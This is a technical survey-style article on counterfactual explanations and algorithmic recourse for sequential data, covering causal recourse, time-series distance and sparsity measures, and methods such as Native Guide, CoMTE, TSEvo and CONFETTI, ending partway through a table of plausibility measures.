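# Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse for sequential data

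## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and sequential data

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of an input for which a model gives a different, desired prediction. Algorithmic recourse consists of the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Researchers developed both ideas mostly on tables with one row per person and one column per attribute, and to some extent on images. But much of the data behind automated decisions is ordered in time, such as heart signals, account histories and logs of the steps in an application. In such data, a change at one moment usually affects later moments, and a person can act only on the moments still to come.

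The usual first example of a counterfactual explanation is a refused loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) starts with an applicant who is told that the bank refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got it at £45,000. This does not reveal how the model works, and the applicant does not need to know. The paper proposes three uses for such statements: understanding a decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to do better next time. The third use requires much stronger assumptions than the other two, and it causes most of the problems with sequential data.

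Their definition also includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant" while some took new values. Changing some recorded values and leaving the rest as they were is an edit, and a counterfactual explanation in the original sense is the smallest edit that produces the desired outcome.

### The basic formulation

Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for a candidate and $f$ for the model. The standard problem is

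$$\min_{x'} \; \mathrm{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where the cost is a distance between the two inputs. If there are more than two classes, the constraint becomes $f(x') = y'$ for a desired class $y'$. A candidate that satisfies the constraint has validity. Proximity is how close it stays to the original, and sparsity is how few values it changes.

Many solvers cannot handle a hard constraint on a neural network's output, so Wachter and colleagues turned it into a penalty:

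$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f$ returns a numerical score, $y'$ is the target score and $d$ is the distance. In practice one fixes $\lambda$, minimises over $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

A toy version of the loan example shows the effect of $\lambda$. Let the score be income divided by 45, with income in thousands of pounds, let the target be 1, and let the distance be the change in income divided by 10. For any $\lambda$ up to 6.75, the minimum is at the original income of 30, because raising income adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. The minimum moves to 34.9 at $\lambda = 10$, 44.0 at $\lambda = 100$ and 44.9 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. A low $\lambda$ therefore gives a close input that the bank would still refuse, and the search has to increase $\lambda$ until the score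 is close enough to the target to count as valid.

For $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of people in the data from the median person):

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

Changing a feature that varies a lot across the population adds little to the distance, and the absolute values favour solutions that alter few features. In their test on law students, the choice of distance affected which feature the explanation emphasised. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and they looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactual for a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39 had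 a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Another student's counterfactual had an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the weighted sum, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score changed, to 34.

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, formulate both problems for time series, which are measurements of one or more quantities in time order, with each quantity forming a channel. The formulas stay the same, but $x$ is now a grid of time points by channels instead of a row of attributes. They point out that the cost measures were also carried over from tabular data.

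### Explaining a prediction and recommending an action

A refused applicant may ask why the bank refused, or what to do about it. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, treat these as two different optimisation problems. The answer to "why" is a profile that would have received the loan, and the formulation above finds it. The answer to "what can I do" is an action, and the search runs over actions:

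$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \; \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^{a}) \neq f(x).$$

$A(x)$ is the set of actions open to this person, and $x^a$ is the record that results after the action and all its consequences. Finding $x'$ requires only the model, while finding $x^a$ requires knowing how the person's attributes depend on one another, which querying the bank's model cannot reveal. The survey covers more than fifty technical papers, and the great majority solve the easier problem of finding $x'$. Karimi and colleagues think finding $x^a$ should take priority.

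*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives an example in which the counterfactual explanation and the useful recourse have almost nothing in common. A student gets five of ten multiple-choice questions right and fails. A correct explanation is that the student would have passed by answering A on question 3 and B on question 6. This is useless for the resit a week later, and advice to revise derivatives and integrals would help the student more.

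Two changes of equal distance can also take different amounts of effort. The distance between two bank balances is the same in both directions, but spending 500 dollars is much easier than saving it. Plausibility, which is how closely a changed input resembles data that could really occur, also does not imply that anyone can make the change. The survey's example is a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a US visa for a conference. Students with the same academic record and a different birthplace do get visas, so the changed profile is plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born.

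The same distinction between explanation and recommendation applies to medical data. An altered heart trace that would have led to another diagnosis can show a physician what the model responds to, but no patient could follow it as an instruction. An app that advises someone with type 2 diabetes to eat fewer carbohydrates is making a recommendation, and Chukwu and colleagues argue that it should therefore model how the meal affects blood glucose at the next time points before running the classifier again.

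### Three kinds of sequential data

An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is a typical signal. In ECG5000, a common benchmark, each recording has one channel with 140 measurements and belongs to one of five classes. A single measurement means little, so cardiologists read shapes, such as an irregular stretch or a missing wave. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026), a survey of algorithms that generate counterfactual explanations for time series classifiers, gives an example of the kind of counterfactual people want here: if a certain spike in a heart-rate series were somewhat lower, the prediction would change from "at risk" to normal. The survey also notes that such edits are delicate because neighbouring time points come from the same process, so changing one may require matching changes in others to keep the pattern realistic.

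A person's changing record is a different kind of series. Monthly income and monthly debt, for example, form two channels with perhaps a few dozen values each. The values are coarse and carry over from month to month (this month's debt includes last month's), and the person controls some of what drives them.

A trace is a finite sequence of discrete events. In a rental application, it might be: submit form, credit check, upload payslip, refusal. Events have no magnitudes to adjust, so one changes a trace by inserting an event, removing one or swapping two, and the result may have a different length. The changed trace must also follow the rules of the process. For example, the landlord cannot run a credit check before the form arrives. The applicant controls only some of the events, such as when to upload the payslip, while the landlord controls the credit check.

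### Three questions about one refusal

When a record is in time order, "what would have changed the decision?" becomes several questions, which are often hard to see in a single row of a table. Suppose a lender grants a loan if the applicant's latest monthly debt is at most £5,000. The applicant starts with a debt of £6,000 and repays £300 a month, but a car repair adds £500 in month 2. Each month's debt is last month's debt, minus the repayment, plus any unplanned borrowing, so in month 3 the lender sees a debt of £5,600 and refuses the loan.

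| Debt in pounds | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 5,700 | 5,900 | 5,600 | | |
| Smallest edit to the record | 5,700 | 5,900 | 5,000 | | |
| Repaying 500 from month 1 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,000 | | |
| Repaying 300 from month 4 | 5,700 | 5,900 | 5,600 | 5,300 | 5,000 |

Changing the last value in the record from 5,600 to 5,000 would flip the prediction. This accurately describes the lender's model, and it would help an applicant who believes that the 5,600 is a typing error. But it makes little sense as an account of the applicant's finances, because her debt would have had to fall by £900 in a month when she repaid £300.

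We can also ask which different past actions would have led to a better result. Repayments of £500 instead of £300 would have been enough, even with the car repair. This answer accounts for how debt builds up. It may help someone review the case or learn from it, but the borrower can no longer change what they repaid in months 1 to 3.

A third question is what the applicant should do from now on. If nothing unexpected happens, she can keep repaying £300 and apply again in month 5. This takes less effort than the answer about the past would suggest, but it adds a risk, because she knows about the earlier repair and can't know what unexpected expenses are coming. Another £500 repair in month 4 would leave her debt at £5,500 in month 5, and the lender would refuse her again.

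Recourse methods for tabular data often treat the last two questions as one. This works if the world is stationary, so that actions that would have produced the right profile in the past will produce it now. Karimi and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote.

### Structural causal models and abduction

The rule for the debt is a small structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents the unobserved influences on that variable at that moment. Each equation assigns the value of its right side to the variable on its left. Debt depends on repayment, and rearranging the equation to put repayment on the left would not make debt a cause of repayment.

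An intervention changes one part of such a system, and everything that depends on that part changes too. A hard intervention sets a variable to a value and removes the influence of its former causes. A soft intervention adds an amount to the variable, which still depends on its causes.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work this through for a loan with two variables. An applicant has a salary $S$ of 75,000 dollars and a bank balance $B$ of 25,000. The bank requires $S + 5B$ to reach 225,000, and hers comes to 200,000. The nearest counterfactual explanations are a balance of 30,000 or a salary of 100,000, each with the other value unchanged. But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

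$$S := U_S, \qquad B := 0.3\,S + U_B.$$

To find out what a salary of 85,000 would do for this particular applicant, one takes three steps.

1. Abduction: infer her noise terms from what she reported. Thirty per cent of 75,000 is 22,500, so $U_B = 25{,}000 - 22{,}500 = 2{,}500$.
2. Action: replace the equation for the salary with $S := 85{,}000$ and leave the equation for the balance alone.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with her own noise. The balance becomes $25{,}500 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$, and $85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000$ is exactly 225,000.

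A raise of 10,000 is enough, although the explanation had suggested 25,000. Relative to the range of each variable, the raise also takes about half as much effort as adding 5,000 to the balance, even though the resulting profile is further from the original.

The choice between a hard and a soft intervention can change the outcome. Suppose the same applicant gets a raise of 5,000 and also borrows 2,500 from her family. A soft intervention adds the borrowed money to her savings, so her balance reaches $24{,}000 + 2{,}500 + 2{,}500 = 29{,}000$ and she meets the threshold. A hard intervention sets the balance to its old value plus 2,500, or 27,500. She then falls 7,500 short of the threshold because this balance leaves out the 1,500 she saves from the raise.

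Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes listed in a counterfactual explanation leads, in general, to the profile it describes only if the changed variables have no effects on other variables. For 50 people whom a model had marked as bad risks in a German credit dataset, actions taken from explanations required on average 39% more effort than the best interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The best intervention cannot require more effort than another feasible action that also works, so only the size of the difference is informative, and only if the causal model is right. The researchers assumed the causal graph and fitted its equations by linear regression.

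Abduction makes the answer specific to the individual. In Beretta's example, 90% of patients treated with a drug end up in good health, compared with 10% of untreated patients. For a patient with the rare noise value that reverses the effect, the same equations imply that the drug did harm. No experiment can confirm a statement like this about one patient, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug.

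*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) starts from a further difficulty with using the three steps for recourse. They reuse the old noise, which is right for a question about the past, but a person who acts and then reapplies faces a second decision with partly new noise. In the paper's example, a student fails an exam, goes to office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability carries over from the first attempt, but sleep and stress may be different. On this view, earlier causal methods cover the special case in which nothing unobserved has changed between the two attempts.

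### Five assumptions from tables and images

Methods for tables and images commonly rest on five assumptions, but some have dropped at least one, so the contrast with sequential data is not absolute.

1. Distance adds up coordinate by coordinate. The weighted sum above compares income with income and age with age. On a signal it compares each time point with the same time point in the other series, and a heartbeat that arrives slightly late counts as many changes. Not every method for tables and images works this way: the survey by Karimi and colleagues lists some that measure distance in a learned feature space or along paths through a graph of real data points.

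2. Closeness to the data is enough for realism. Work on images has at least disposed of the cruder belief that a small change is a realistic one. As Wachter and colleagues observe, barely visible changes can flip an image classifier, apparently because the new pictures lie just outside the "space of real-images". Later methods therefore keep candidates within permitted ranges, in dense regions of the data or near a real example. This still falls short for the borrower above. Plenty of real records may resemble 5,700, 5,900, 5,000, and she could not have produced that one by repaying £300 a month. Causal methods for tables go further, because they derive the new record from equations.

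3. Inputs can be set independently. Wachter and colleagues call this assumption naive themselves and defend it for audits, where correcting one wrong entry in a file need not move any other. For actions it can mislead in either direction. Savings made the salary raise more effective than it looked, whereas in an example from Plečko and colleagues the dependence works against the applicant. A lender requires income to exceed spending by 1, and the applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If the two are independent, 0.5 more income is enough. If she spends a share $\alpha$ of every extra unit, she needs $0.5/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2.5 for $\alpha = 0.8$. From $\alpha = 1$ upwards no raise will ever do. Causal methods for tables drop the independence assumption within a single row, which leaves open how a change travels on into later months.

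4. Actions can be taken at once and in any order. The objective adds up the costs of a set of changes and contains no clock. Causal methods for tables relax this a little through preconditions, for instance that heart surgery becomes possible only after medication has brought blood pressure under control, and the survey lists a 2019 method that constructs sequences of actions. Duration is mostly missing. In the German credit test, the nearest counterfactual for one 32-year-old man was the same man six years older. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues advised him to wait one year and ask for 800 dollars less. In both cases waiting is simply a new value for "age", as though nothing would happen in the meantime except what age itself brings about.

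5. The world stands still until the person reapplies. This covers the lender's model as well as the equations behind the person's record. Image methods seldom face the issue, since nobody has to act on a picture and come back with it. Causal methods for tables mostly keep the assumption, although Plečko and colleagues let a person's noise terms change between the two decisions. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) puts it to the test on simulated data with different trends, comparing recommendations that have a safety margin with ones that take time into account. For the borrower the danger is easy to picture: if the lender lowers its limit from £5,000 to £4,800 while she is repaying, she does everything right for two months and gets a second refusal.

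## The smallest change to a time series

One can measure how much a counterfactual explanation changes a recording with $m$ time points and $d$ channels by adding up the differences in value, or by counting the values, stretches of time or channels that changed. Which of two changes is smaller often depends on the measure, so anyone who designs a method for time series has to choose among these measures.

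### Distance when timing varies

Take three short series:

$$A = (0,0,3,0,0,0), \quad B = (0,0,0,3,0,0), \quad C = (0,0,0,0,0,0).$$

$A$ and $B$ contain the same pulse, one step apart, and $C$ contains no pulse. The sum of the absolute differences at each time point is $3 + 3 = 6$ between $A$ and $B$ but 3 between $A$ and $C$, so removing the pulse counts as a smaller change than delaying it by one step. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, ranks the two changes the same way (4.2 and 3). The Chebyshev distance, the largest single difference, is 3 in both cases.

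Dynamic time warping aligns the two series before it compares them. An alignment is a list of pairs $(i, j)$ that match point $i$ of one series with point $j$ of the other. It starts with the two first points, ends with the two last points, and at each step moves forward by one in either series or in both. Every point therefore gets at least one partner, and the order never reverses, but one point may have several partners. The distance is the total difference along the cheapest alignment, which one finds by filling in a table:

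$$D(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The table starts from $D(1,1) = |a_1 - b_1|$, and $D(m,m)$ is the distance. For $A$ and $B$, the alignment (1,1), (2,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6), (6,6) matches every zero with a zero and the 3 with the 3, so the distance is 0. For $A$ and $C$, the 3 has to match at least one zero, so the distance is 3, and dynamic time warping reverses the ranking by placing $B$ closer to $A$ than $C$ is.

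Whether that is an improvement depends on what the classes mean. It helps when a heartbeat arrives late. But if a model distinguishes morning peaks in electricity use from evening peaks, $A$ and $B$ could belong to different classes even though the dynamic time warping distance between them is 0. Stretching a pulse can also leave the distance at 0. For example, the series $(0,0,3,3,3,0)$ is at distance 0 from $A$, although its pulse lasts three times as long. Users can reduce both effects by limiting how far apart in time two matched points may be.

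In *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) think dynamic time warping is often more appropriate than Euclidean distance for time series, but they used Euclidean distance to find similar series in their experiments. Most of the methods below also compare series point by point.

### Counting values, segments and channels

Sparsity can also be defined in several ways. Suppose a recording has three channels with ten time points each, and three candidate counterfactuals all produce the desired prediction.

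| Candidate | Changed values | Changed segments | Changed channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: all of channel 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Q: time points 4 and 5 in every channel | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| R: two isolated points in each of channels 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A segment here is an unbroken run of changed values in one channel. From smallest to largest, the changes rank R, Q, P by number of changed values; P, Q, R by number of segments; and P, R, Q by number of channels. If a window across all channels counts as a single segment, Q ties with P on segments.

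Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, found this disagreement in real comparisons. Methods that change one unbroken stretch per channel do well on the number of segments, but they also change values that could have stayed as they were. Their own method, Multi-SpaCE, uses a genetic algorithm to choose which values to replace, and it penalises the number of segments through

$$\left(\frac{\text{segments}}{\text{half the number of values}}\right)^{0.25}.$$

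With one channel of 100 points, the penalty is 0.38 for one segment, 0.45 for two and 0.67 for ten, so each further segment adds less than the one before. To compare methods, Refoyo and Luengo averaged the normalised share of changed values and the normalised number of segments into one score. Multi-SpaCE had the lowest median score on datasets with one channel, but CoMTE, which swaps whole channels, did better on one dataset of traffic recordings with 963 channels. The score weights both measures equally, so someone who cares mainly about one of them could rank the methods differently.

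A small distance also means little if validity is low. In the same tests, a method called Glacier averaged a Euclidean distance of 0.15 on the heart recordings of ECG200, compared with 4.07 for Native Guide, the method of Delaney and colleagues. But Glacier changed the prediction in only 4% of cases, while Native Guide changed it in all of them. Refoyo and Luengo averaged distances over successful cases only, so Glacier's average covers just that 4%.

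### Native Guide: copying one segment

Some psychologically motivated work recommends that counterfactuals for tabular data change at most two features. Delaney and colleagues argue that a sparse change to a time series should alter one contiguous segment rather than two single time points, because the information that distinguishes classes usually lies in a stretch of neighbouring points.

Native Guide starts from the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the series in the training data that is closest to the original but belongs to another class. It then takes these steps:

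1. Give each time point of the neighbour a weight for its influence on the classification. For suitable convolutional networks, a class activation map supplies these weights from the network's last convolutional layer.
2. Find the short segment with the most weight and copy its values into the original series at the same time points.
3. If the prediction does not change, lengthen the segment and try again.

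In the worst case, the segment grows to the full length of the series and the result is the neighbour itself, so the search always ends with a valid counterfactual.

Suppose a classifier raises an alarm whenever a value exceeds 2. The original series is $A = (0,0,3,0,0,0)$, and the nearest series without an alarm is $(1,0,1,1,0,1)$, at a summed absolute difference of 5. If the third time point has the most weight, Native Guide copies the neighbour's value there and obtains $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$, which raises no alarm and is 2 away from the original. The relative counterfactual distance, $2/5 = 0.4$, compares this distance with the neighbour's. Lowering the 3 to 2 would have been enough, at a distance of 1, but Native Guide can only copy values from the neighbour, so the change it finds need not be the smallest possible.

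Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on five datasets with one channel each: simulated shapes, pedestrian traffic, coffee spectra, heartbeats and hand movements. The classifier was a convolutional network. One baseline returned the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged, and the other was the optimisation of Wachter and colleagues. Both Native Guide and the optimisation produced series significantly closer to the original than the neighbour was, by summed absolute difference and by Euclidean distance. But the optimised series were consistently further from the original than the neighbour was when distance was measured by the largest single difference. The optimisation changed a few scattered points by large amounts, which left erratic spikes in the signal.

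On ECG200, one algorithm for detecting unusual data flagged 50% of the optimised series and 16% of those from Native Guide. Across five datasets and four such algorithms, Native Guide did worse in only one of the twenty comparisons. Delaney and colleagues conclude that good counterfactuals for time series are not necessarily the closest ones.

Restricting the change to one segment puts the counterfactual farther from the original series. Refoyo and Luengo ran Native Guide on 15 datasets, and its counterfactuals were valid every time. Multi-SpaCE, which copies from the same kind of neighbour but can use several segments, produced counterfactuals closer to the original on 14 of the datasets. On FordA, a set of engine sensor readings, the average Euclidean distance was 13.7 for Native Guide and 5.9 for Multi-SpaCE.

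### CoMTE: swapping whole channels

Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) designed the explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* for supercomputer administrators, who use classifiers to find faults such as memory leaks. Each input may contain more than 800 channels of measurements, and an administrator often has to research what a single channel means. The number of channels in an explanation therefore matters more to them than the number of time points.

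Their method, CoMTE, picks a real series from the desired class, which they call the distractor, and replaces some channels of the original with the same channels of the distractor. If $k$ is the number of swapped channels and $f_c(x')$ the model's probability for the desired class, the aim is to minimise

$$(1 - f_c(x'))^2 + \lambda k.$$

In practice they relax this to

$$\big(\max(0,\; 0.95 - f_c(x'))\big)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\; k - 3).$$

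The method now accepts a probability of 0.95 and does not penalize the first three swaps. Ates and colleagues chose three because research on human explanation suggests people can comfortably take in about that many features.

Finding the best set of channels is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one member of each of several given sets. Each element becomes a channel with a single value, 0 in the original and 1 in the distractor. The classifier is a random forest with one decision tree per set, and a tree votes for the desired class if any channel in its set is 1. The smallest group of swaps that makes every tree vote for the desired class is then the smallest hitting set, so an efficient algorithm for finding the explanation would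 also solve the hitting set problem efficiently.

CoMTE therefore uses heuristics. Its distractors are a few training series that are close to the original and correctly classified by the model as the desired class. A greedy search tries each remaining channel, keeps the swap that raises the probability most, and repeats until the probability is high enough. This can take more swaps than necessary. Suppose swapping channel $a$ makes trees 1, 2, 4 and 5 vote for the desired class, channel $b$ does so for trees 1, 2 and 3, and channel $c$ for trees 4, 5 and 6. Swapping $b$ and $c$ is enough to get all six votes, but the greedy search starts with $a$, still needs both $b$ and $c$, and ends with three swaps instead of two. A faster alternative starts from a random selection of channels and makes random changes to it, keeping those that do not worsen the objective. It then removes channels that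 have no effect on the probability.

The experiments used three collections of supercomputer measurements, with 563 to 839 channels, and NATOPS, a set of recorded arm signals with 24 channels. The baselines were random selection and two popular methods that score each feature's influence, LIME and SHAP. CoMTE usually returned fewer than three channels, though difficult cases required up to ten. For one memory leak it returned two channels, both counting memory allocations, while SHAP listed 187 features. To check whether the short lists were correct, Ates and colleagues also explained simple models that used fewer than ten known features. CoMTE returned only channels that the models used, while LIME sometimes included unused ones. None of the baselines produces counterfactuals, so these experiments do not show whether another counterfactual method would have found smaller changes.

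A classification cannot always be corrected by swapping only a few channels. In one case, a fault detector had classified a run with a network fault as healthy, and CoMTE had to swap six network channels to correct the error. The detector had learned that these measurements rise and fall together, so changing one without the others did not change its decision.

### TSEvo: several objectives at once

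TSEvo, which Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma presented in 2022, is not restricted to changing one segment or whole channels. Höllig (2025), in *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes its three objectives: a small average absolute change, a small share of changed values, and a high probability of the desired class. Usually, no single candidate is best on all three.

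The search compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, suppose the model assigns three candidates to the desired class with the same probability. P has an average change of 2 and alters half of the values, Q has an average change of 3 and alters a fifth, and R has an average change of 4 and alters half. P dominates R. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so both remain, and a user who wants a single answer must decide which objective matters more.

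TSEvo begins with a population of copies of the original series, each with its own random segment length. In every round it ranks the candidates by dominance, selects good ones, and combines pairs of them by exchanging segments. It also alters candidates at random in one of three ways:

- It copies a segment from a real series that the model assigns to a different class.
- It exchanges a band of frequencies with such a series, which changes the rhythm of the signal.
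- It replaces a value with a random draw from the values typical of those series at that moment.

In the combined version, each candidate has its own type of change, and selection favours the types that work well on the given data.

Höllig compared the types on the first 20 test series of each of ten datasets. Copying segments gave the smallest changes on average, both in size and in the share of values affected. On CBF, a set of simulated shapes, the average change was 0.22 for copied segments, 0.28 for frequency bands and 0.59 for random draws. But on the hand movements in GunPoint, random draws did best, at 0.16 compared with 0.25 for copied segments. Exchanging a frequency band makes slight changes all along the series, so a reader can hardly see what has changed, even if the total change is small.

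### CONFETTI: a few values inside one window

CONFETTI, a method for recordings with several channels, uses all three ideas. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. The method combines the neighbour and weights of Native Guide with a search over several objectives. It can change any channel, but it need not replace the whole channel.

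The method first finds the nearest unlike neighbour that the model assigns to its class with at least a chosen probability $\theta$. It then finds the window of two time points with the most weight in the neighbour's class activation map and copies it into the original series in all channels. It lengthens the window until the probability of the desired class reaches $\theta$.

Up to this point CONFETTI works much like Native Guide. But a window of ten time points in six channels contains 60 values, and many of them may not need to change. CONFETTI therefore uses a genetic algorithm to choose, for each value in the window, whether to take it from the neighbour or keep the original. The search favours high confidence (the model's probability for the desired class), few changed values and a small distance, and it rejects any candidate whose probability is below $\theta$. CONFETTI repeats the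 search with different window lengths to find how short the window can be. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines which solution the user sees first, with 0 favouring few changes and 1 favouring high confidence.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues prove that no result changes more values than the first copied window did. This does not show that the result is the smallest possible change, since a different neighbour or window might allow a smaller one.

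Paredes Cetina and colleagues tested CONFETTI on seven datasets of movements, gestures and speech, with 2 to 24 channels and 30 to 207 time points, and on two types of neural network. The baselines were CoMTE, TSEvo and SETS, which replaces short patterns typical of a class. The table gives averages for one of the networks, and results for the other were similar. Sparsity here is the share of values left unchanged, so higher is better, whereas Refoyo and Luengo report the share changed.

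| Method | Validity | Values left unchanged | Confidence | Summed absolute change | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 93% | 54% | 0.86 | 284 | 341 |
| SETS | 77% | 2% | 0.76 | 924 | 84 |
| TSEvo | 80% | 1% | 0.80 | 955 | 8,625 |
| CONFETTI, few changes ($\theta = 0.51$, $\alpha = 0$) | 100% | 88% | 0.59 | 100 | 204 |
| CONFETTI, high confidence ($\theta = 0.95$, $\alpha = 0.5$) | 100% | 81% | 0.97 | 146 | 224 |

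The last two rows show that, in the setting with the fewest changes, the model only narrowly predicts the new class. Requiring a probability of 0.95 for that class raises the summed change by almost half, but the share of values changed by only seven percentage points. This stricter setting still changes less than CoMTE and reaches higher confidence.

The size of CoMTE's changes depends heavily on the number of channels. Swapping two of 839 channels is a tiny change, but Libras, a dataset of sign language movements, has only two channels. CoMTE left just 25% of the values in Libras unchanged. Since swapping one channel would leave about 50% unchanged, CoMTE must have replaced both in roughly half of the cases.

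TSEvo's result calls for some caution because Paredes Cetina and colleagues allowed it at most 100 rounds of search. The example in FZI's *TSEvo*, a documentation page from the German research centre that publishes the software, uses 500. More rounds might have produced smaller changes, but they would also have lengthened a run time already about 40 times CONFETTI's. Exchanged frequency bands could explain why TSEvo altered nearly every value, but would not by themselves explain the large summed change.

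Removing the first stage of CONFETTI, with its weights and copied window, had little effect on the share of unchanged values, but it raised the summed change from 107 to 145 on one network and from 111 to 168 on the other. The weights therefore help the method find time points where a smaller change in value is enough.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues also compared distances, including Euclidean distance and dynamic time warping, and found no significant difference on any measure. The series from the start of this section suggest that the choice should matter. If the original is $A$ and its nearest unlike neighbour is $B$, copying only the third value deletes the pulse, and copying the third and fourth values moves it. The deletion is the smaller change by summed absolute difference, but the move is smaller by dynamic time warping. One possible reason for the result is that CONFETTI separately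 counts changed values, and the deletion changes fewer values whichever distance is used. Seven datasets are also too few to detect a modest effect. The average summed change was 102 with Euclidean distance and 121 with dynamic time warping, but the standard deviations were above 110.

CONFETTI, like Native Guide and CoMTE, takes its new values from real recordings, whereas generative methods produce them with a learned model of the data.

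### A small edit and a small effort

The main argument for small changes is that they are easier for the reader to understand. According to research in psychology and philosophy cited by Ates and colleagues, people prefer one or two causes to a complete list. A small change also keeps the explanation close to the person's own case. A cardiologist who sees a patient's heartbeat with one stretch altered can tell where the model found the difference. If the explanation is a heartbeat from another patient, the two recordings may differ everywhere, and most of the differences may have nothing to do with the prediction.

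This argument supports changes that are easy to read, but it is less clear that any of the measures above captures readability. The experiments with Native Guide, CoMTE and CONFETTI measured distances, counts and model behaviour, and did not ask people to use the explanations. Delaney et al. and Ates et al. both name user studies as future work. We therefore don't yet know whether a doctor would rather see one long altered segment or three short ones.

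A more basic objection, which the bank balance example also raised, is that changes of equal size can take very different effort. Suppose a model flags a person whose resting heart rate averages more than 70 beats per minute over 30 days, and someone's average is 72. The total has to fall by 60, which could mean lowering one day's value by 60 or every day's value by 2. The summed change is the same, and each option changes one segment in one channel. The first option does better on a count of changed values because it changes one instead of 30, but no action would produce a day with a resting heart rate of about 12. The second could result from a single decision to exercise regularly, although it might take months to work. Changing many values can also take little effort. Refitting a loose sensor takes a minute and may alter every value in the next recording.

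One defense of small edits is that they can explain a prediction without recommending an action. CoMTE showed that the detector would have caught a network fault it missed if network traffic had been higher. No administrator would want to increase the traffic, but the explanation is still useful because it shows that the detector misses weaker faults of this kind. Similarly, Native Guide changed a part of the coffee spectra that carries information about caffeine. Nobody can act on this by altering the beans, but it shows that the classifier uses a chemically sensible difference between two species of coffee.

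This reply works as long as people use the result only to understand the model. Schlegel and Seidl note that counterfactuals for time series often also serve as recommendations. Paredes Cetina and colleagues call CONFETTI's results "actionable insights", but their experiments contain no actions, and none of their measures accounts for effort or feasibility.

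## Realistic changes to a time series

A changed input is plausible if it resembles data that could really occur. For a table, checking that each value and each combination of values is normal catches many implausible changes. In a time series, every value can be normal while the sequence is impossible, because trends, rhythms and rates of change depend on several values at once.

Suppose the water in a boiler can warm or cool by at most 3 degrees a minute and normally stays between 20 and 80 degrees. A sensor records 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50 degrees in successive minutes. A counterfactual that changes only the third value, to 70, stays within the normal range but is unrealistic, because the water would have to gain 28 degrees in one minute and lose 24 in the next.

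Reordering a time series can remove its rhythm without introducing new values. The regular wave $(0,1,0,-1,0,1,0,-1)$ and its reordering $(1,1,0,0,0,0,-1,-1)$ contain the same eight numbers, so they have the same range, mean and spread. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a shifted copy of itself, distinguishes them. For a shift of two steps, it is −0.75 for the wave and 0 for the reordering.

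Schlegel and Seidl count autocorrelation and frequency content as part of plausibility, along with simple limits on values. Few of the methods they survey ensure that their changes preserve long trends or seasonal patterns. The field also has no agreed measure of plausibility over time, which makes it hard to compare results across papers.

### What carries over from images

For images, generative models have done much to solve this problem. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Steering each step towards the desired class produces a counterfactual. According to *FiRe* (2026), diffusion became a major direction because such models capture well what images look like. The method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses a mask to confine the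 changes to the regions that matter for the prediction.

As with images, a generative model can learn from examples what time series look like, and the search can then be limited to series that the model can produce. Image generators usually learn from very large collections, but time series datasets are often much smaller. The standard training set has 28 series for the coffee spectra and 23 for TwoLeadECG, a set of heartbeats.

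Using a mask to limit changes to one part of the input is also less safe for time series than for images. The background of a photograph can usually stay the same when a face changes, but if someone's debt had been lower in March, the figures for April and May would almost certainly have been different too. Most people notice at once when a generated face is wrong, but few could spot an impossible vibration signal, so researchers rely heavily on numerical measures of realism.

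### Measures of plausibility

| Measure | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Share of values within the range of the desired class | Ignores the order of the values |
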